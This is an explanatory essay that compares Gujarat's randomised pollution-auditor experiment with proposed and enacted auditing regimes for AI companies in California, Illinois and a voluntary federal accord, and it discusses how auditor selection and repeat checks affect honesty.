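In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the factory and the state's pollution board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

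The old system had safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified staff and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. But it considered the audits too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so auditors risked little by filing false reports.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test new rules over two years at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They placed 233 factories, chosen at random, under the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

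1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

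The colleges also repeated readings at some of the other 240 factories to measure honesty under the old rules. There, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the standard, often by a small margin that would attract little attention. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

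Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The board reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so these factories had the most to lose from an accurate report.

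The new rules did not bring in factories that avoided audits altogether. Each year, around 30% of the factories in both groups submitted no report, some because they disputed that they had to and others because they had closed.

### Why assignment alone would not be enough

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, and the example of the two payment companies helps explain why. There, a strict company paid for its checks and also lost clients to a lax rival. Random assignment leaves the expense of the checks but prevents the loss of clients, even with dozens of competing auditors. Each auditor is then in the position of a monopolist with captive clients.

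But an auditor whose clients cannot switch to another can still take the fee and invent the readings. The repeat checks made this risky. Without them, a factory could also have bribed its assigned auditor fairly safely. And if factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the checks.

The accuracy bonus was probably too small to keep auditors honest by itself. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top half in accuracy earned an auditor 17,500 rupees more per factory, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. There is some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the bonus improved reporting further.

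A permanent version might work less well, because factories and auditors would have more time to find ways around it. It would also need lasting funding. The researchers raised the central fund for the study, but a state could instead charge every factory a levy, so that factories would still pay for audits without choosing their auditors.

### A market for private AI regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set targets and license private regulators to check whether AI companies met them (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, *Both Eyes Open*, 2023). Every company would have to use one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for its business.

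Supporters hope private regulators could keep up with AI better than officials can, by hiring specialists and developing better ways to detect unsafe behaviour. But since each company would choose its own regulator, the market could end up like Gujarat's, with regulators competing to be cheap and lenient.

Bova and colleagues use a model of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies to study how the government should pay regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests, which cost 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. A regulator that doesn't invest catches no unsafe companies.

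Each company sees its regulator's choice before deciding how to behave. Neglecting safety helps a company win a race for a large prize, but it risks a disaster, and the company has to slow down if its regulator catches it. A company can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when its regulator has invested. Over time, regulators and companies copy whatever has earned their peers the most.

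The government could pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Or it could use what Bova and colleagues call "vigilant" incentives, which pay every regulator but take the money back from one that misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator earns:

| What companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't invest | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator doesn't invest |
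|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because good tests deter companies from being unsafe. A regulator that invests in such tests therefore catches nobody and cannot recover its costs, however large the bounty. Regulators then stop investing, and companies stay unsafe even when the risks are high enough that society would want them to be careful.

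Vigilant incentives reward a regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour by companies. When companies are safe only if the regulator invests in tests, investing earns it 0.2 and not investing earns it nothing. The payment only has to exceed the cost of the tests. Many, but not all, regulators in the model then invest. If every company is safe anyway, a regulator earns more by neglecting its tests, and unsafe behaviour can return.

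If companies ignore the regulator altogether, investing is profitable only when the payment is above about 2.8. Bova and colleagues warn that such large payments would also lead regulators to slow down companies whose systems pose little risk. With moderate payments, the private regulators in their model balance safety against overregulation better than a government that regulates companies directly.

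The model leaves out auditor shopping, however. It matches each company with a regulator, so a company can't leave a strict regulator for a lax one. It also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator missed.

Relaxing these assumptions makes the government's job harder. Suppose the payment is 2, companies are safe only when the regulator invests, and the government discovers only a share q of the missed cases. A regulator then earns 1 per client if it invests and 2(1 − q) if it doesn't, so investing is more profitable only if q is above 50%. If a lax regulator could also take a fifth of a strict rival's clients, as in the worked example, q would have to be above about 60%.

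A government that can find that many unsafe companies on its own has less need for private regulators. It would not need to find as many if regulators had more to lose. If companies could not choose their auditors and repeat checks like Gujarat's caught one in five missed cases, a penalty of more than five times the cost of the tests would be enough. Losing a licence could have the same effect if the licence is valuable and the government is willing to revoke it.

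### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first, which requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and develop procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports. An AI company can pay such an organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

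No company has to hire a designated auditor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". An AI company can still use an auditor that has lost its designation, so the loss may hurt the auditor less than losing browsers' trust hurts a certificate issuer.

The bill changed a great deal before it passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by AI that a private organization had certified. A lenient certifier could then have sold its clients valuable legal protection. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a later version that included a new state commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

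The final law has none of these features. An audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. A victim's lawyer can still argue that the auditor was careless, which makes a lenient audit worth less.

The second law has more force. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't assess its own work or have other financial ties to the client that could affect its judgement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

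Registration mostly requires paying a fee and supplying information, and the law states that it is not an endorsement. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it, so an auditor who hopes to join an AI company could start negotiating the day after signing a favourable report.

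### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a voluntary accord

Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

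The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and send that version to state officials. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework.

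The audit mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements for that framework, which the developer writes itself. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, but leaves the developer a lot of discretion. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had kept its promises even if those promises were weak.

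In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could still replace a strict auditor or drop audits altogether.

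| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The pollution board, in principle | The board, or the factory by hiring another |
| Gujarat, tested rules | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges repeat a fifth of the readings | The board |
| California | The AI company | The AI company, but not by result | A state agency, mainly after complaints | The agency, or the company by hiring another |
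| Illinois | The AI company | The AI company, but not by result | Officials and the public can read a redacted report | The company, by hiring another the next year |

On the first two questions, the American laws resemble Gujarat's old rules much more than the new rules that worked. The ban on paying by result is an improvement, because factories in Gujarat could make payment depend on a favourable report. But an auditor that hopes for five more years of work from a client still has a strong reason to please it. California's laws also don't require anyone to repeat part of an audit. Duflo and colleagues discovered that auditors were inventing results by repeating parts of their audits.

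AI auditors may still behave better than Gujarat's did. A few famous companies will attract far more scrutiny than hundreds of textile plants, and an auditor that misses a serious danger could lose its reputation. The published reports will help less the more the companies redact.

### Who should choose

AI developers have some good reasons to want to choose their auditors. Any competent laboratory can measure the pollution in wastewater, but few people can judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A random draw might pick an auditor without the right skills, or one that also works for a competitor and would have to see the developer's secrets. New testing firms might also find it harder to attract investment if customers were assigned at random.

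Letting developers veto an auditor would address the first two problems, but every veto brings back some auditor shopping. Suppose one of five qualified auditors is lenient. A random draw gives a developer the lenient auditor 20% of the time. If it can reject one auditor and draw again from the rest, its chance rises to 40%, and with four vetoes it can always get the lenient one. It would be better to let a developer reject an auditor only for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest, that someone else has to accept.

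Random assignment also doesn't have to end competition between auditors. Gujarat's auditors received factories to audit in proportion to their number of certified teams. A state could instead give more work to auditors whose results held up in repeat checks. A new firm with better tests could then grow by being accurate, and auditors would compete to satisfy the state instead of their clients.

The agency that assigns auditors would have a great deal of power. It would itself be a scarce gatekeeper, and it could favour friendly auditors or judge them with poor tests. Drawing the assignments by lot in public and publishing the results of repeat checks would limit favouritism but not the risk of poor tests.

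Companies also tend to resist losing the power to choose their auditors. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress gave a new body the power to decide who could audit public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

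Repeat checks may be easier to introduce, because developers could keep their auditors. From 2028, Illinois could have a second team repeat part of some audits without telling the first auditor which ones. This would work best for tests that both teams can run on the same version of a model. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a company's internal controls are adequate, so that kind of disagreement would be much weaker evidence of leniency than a false pollution reading was in Gujarat.
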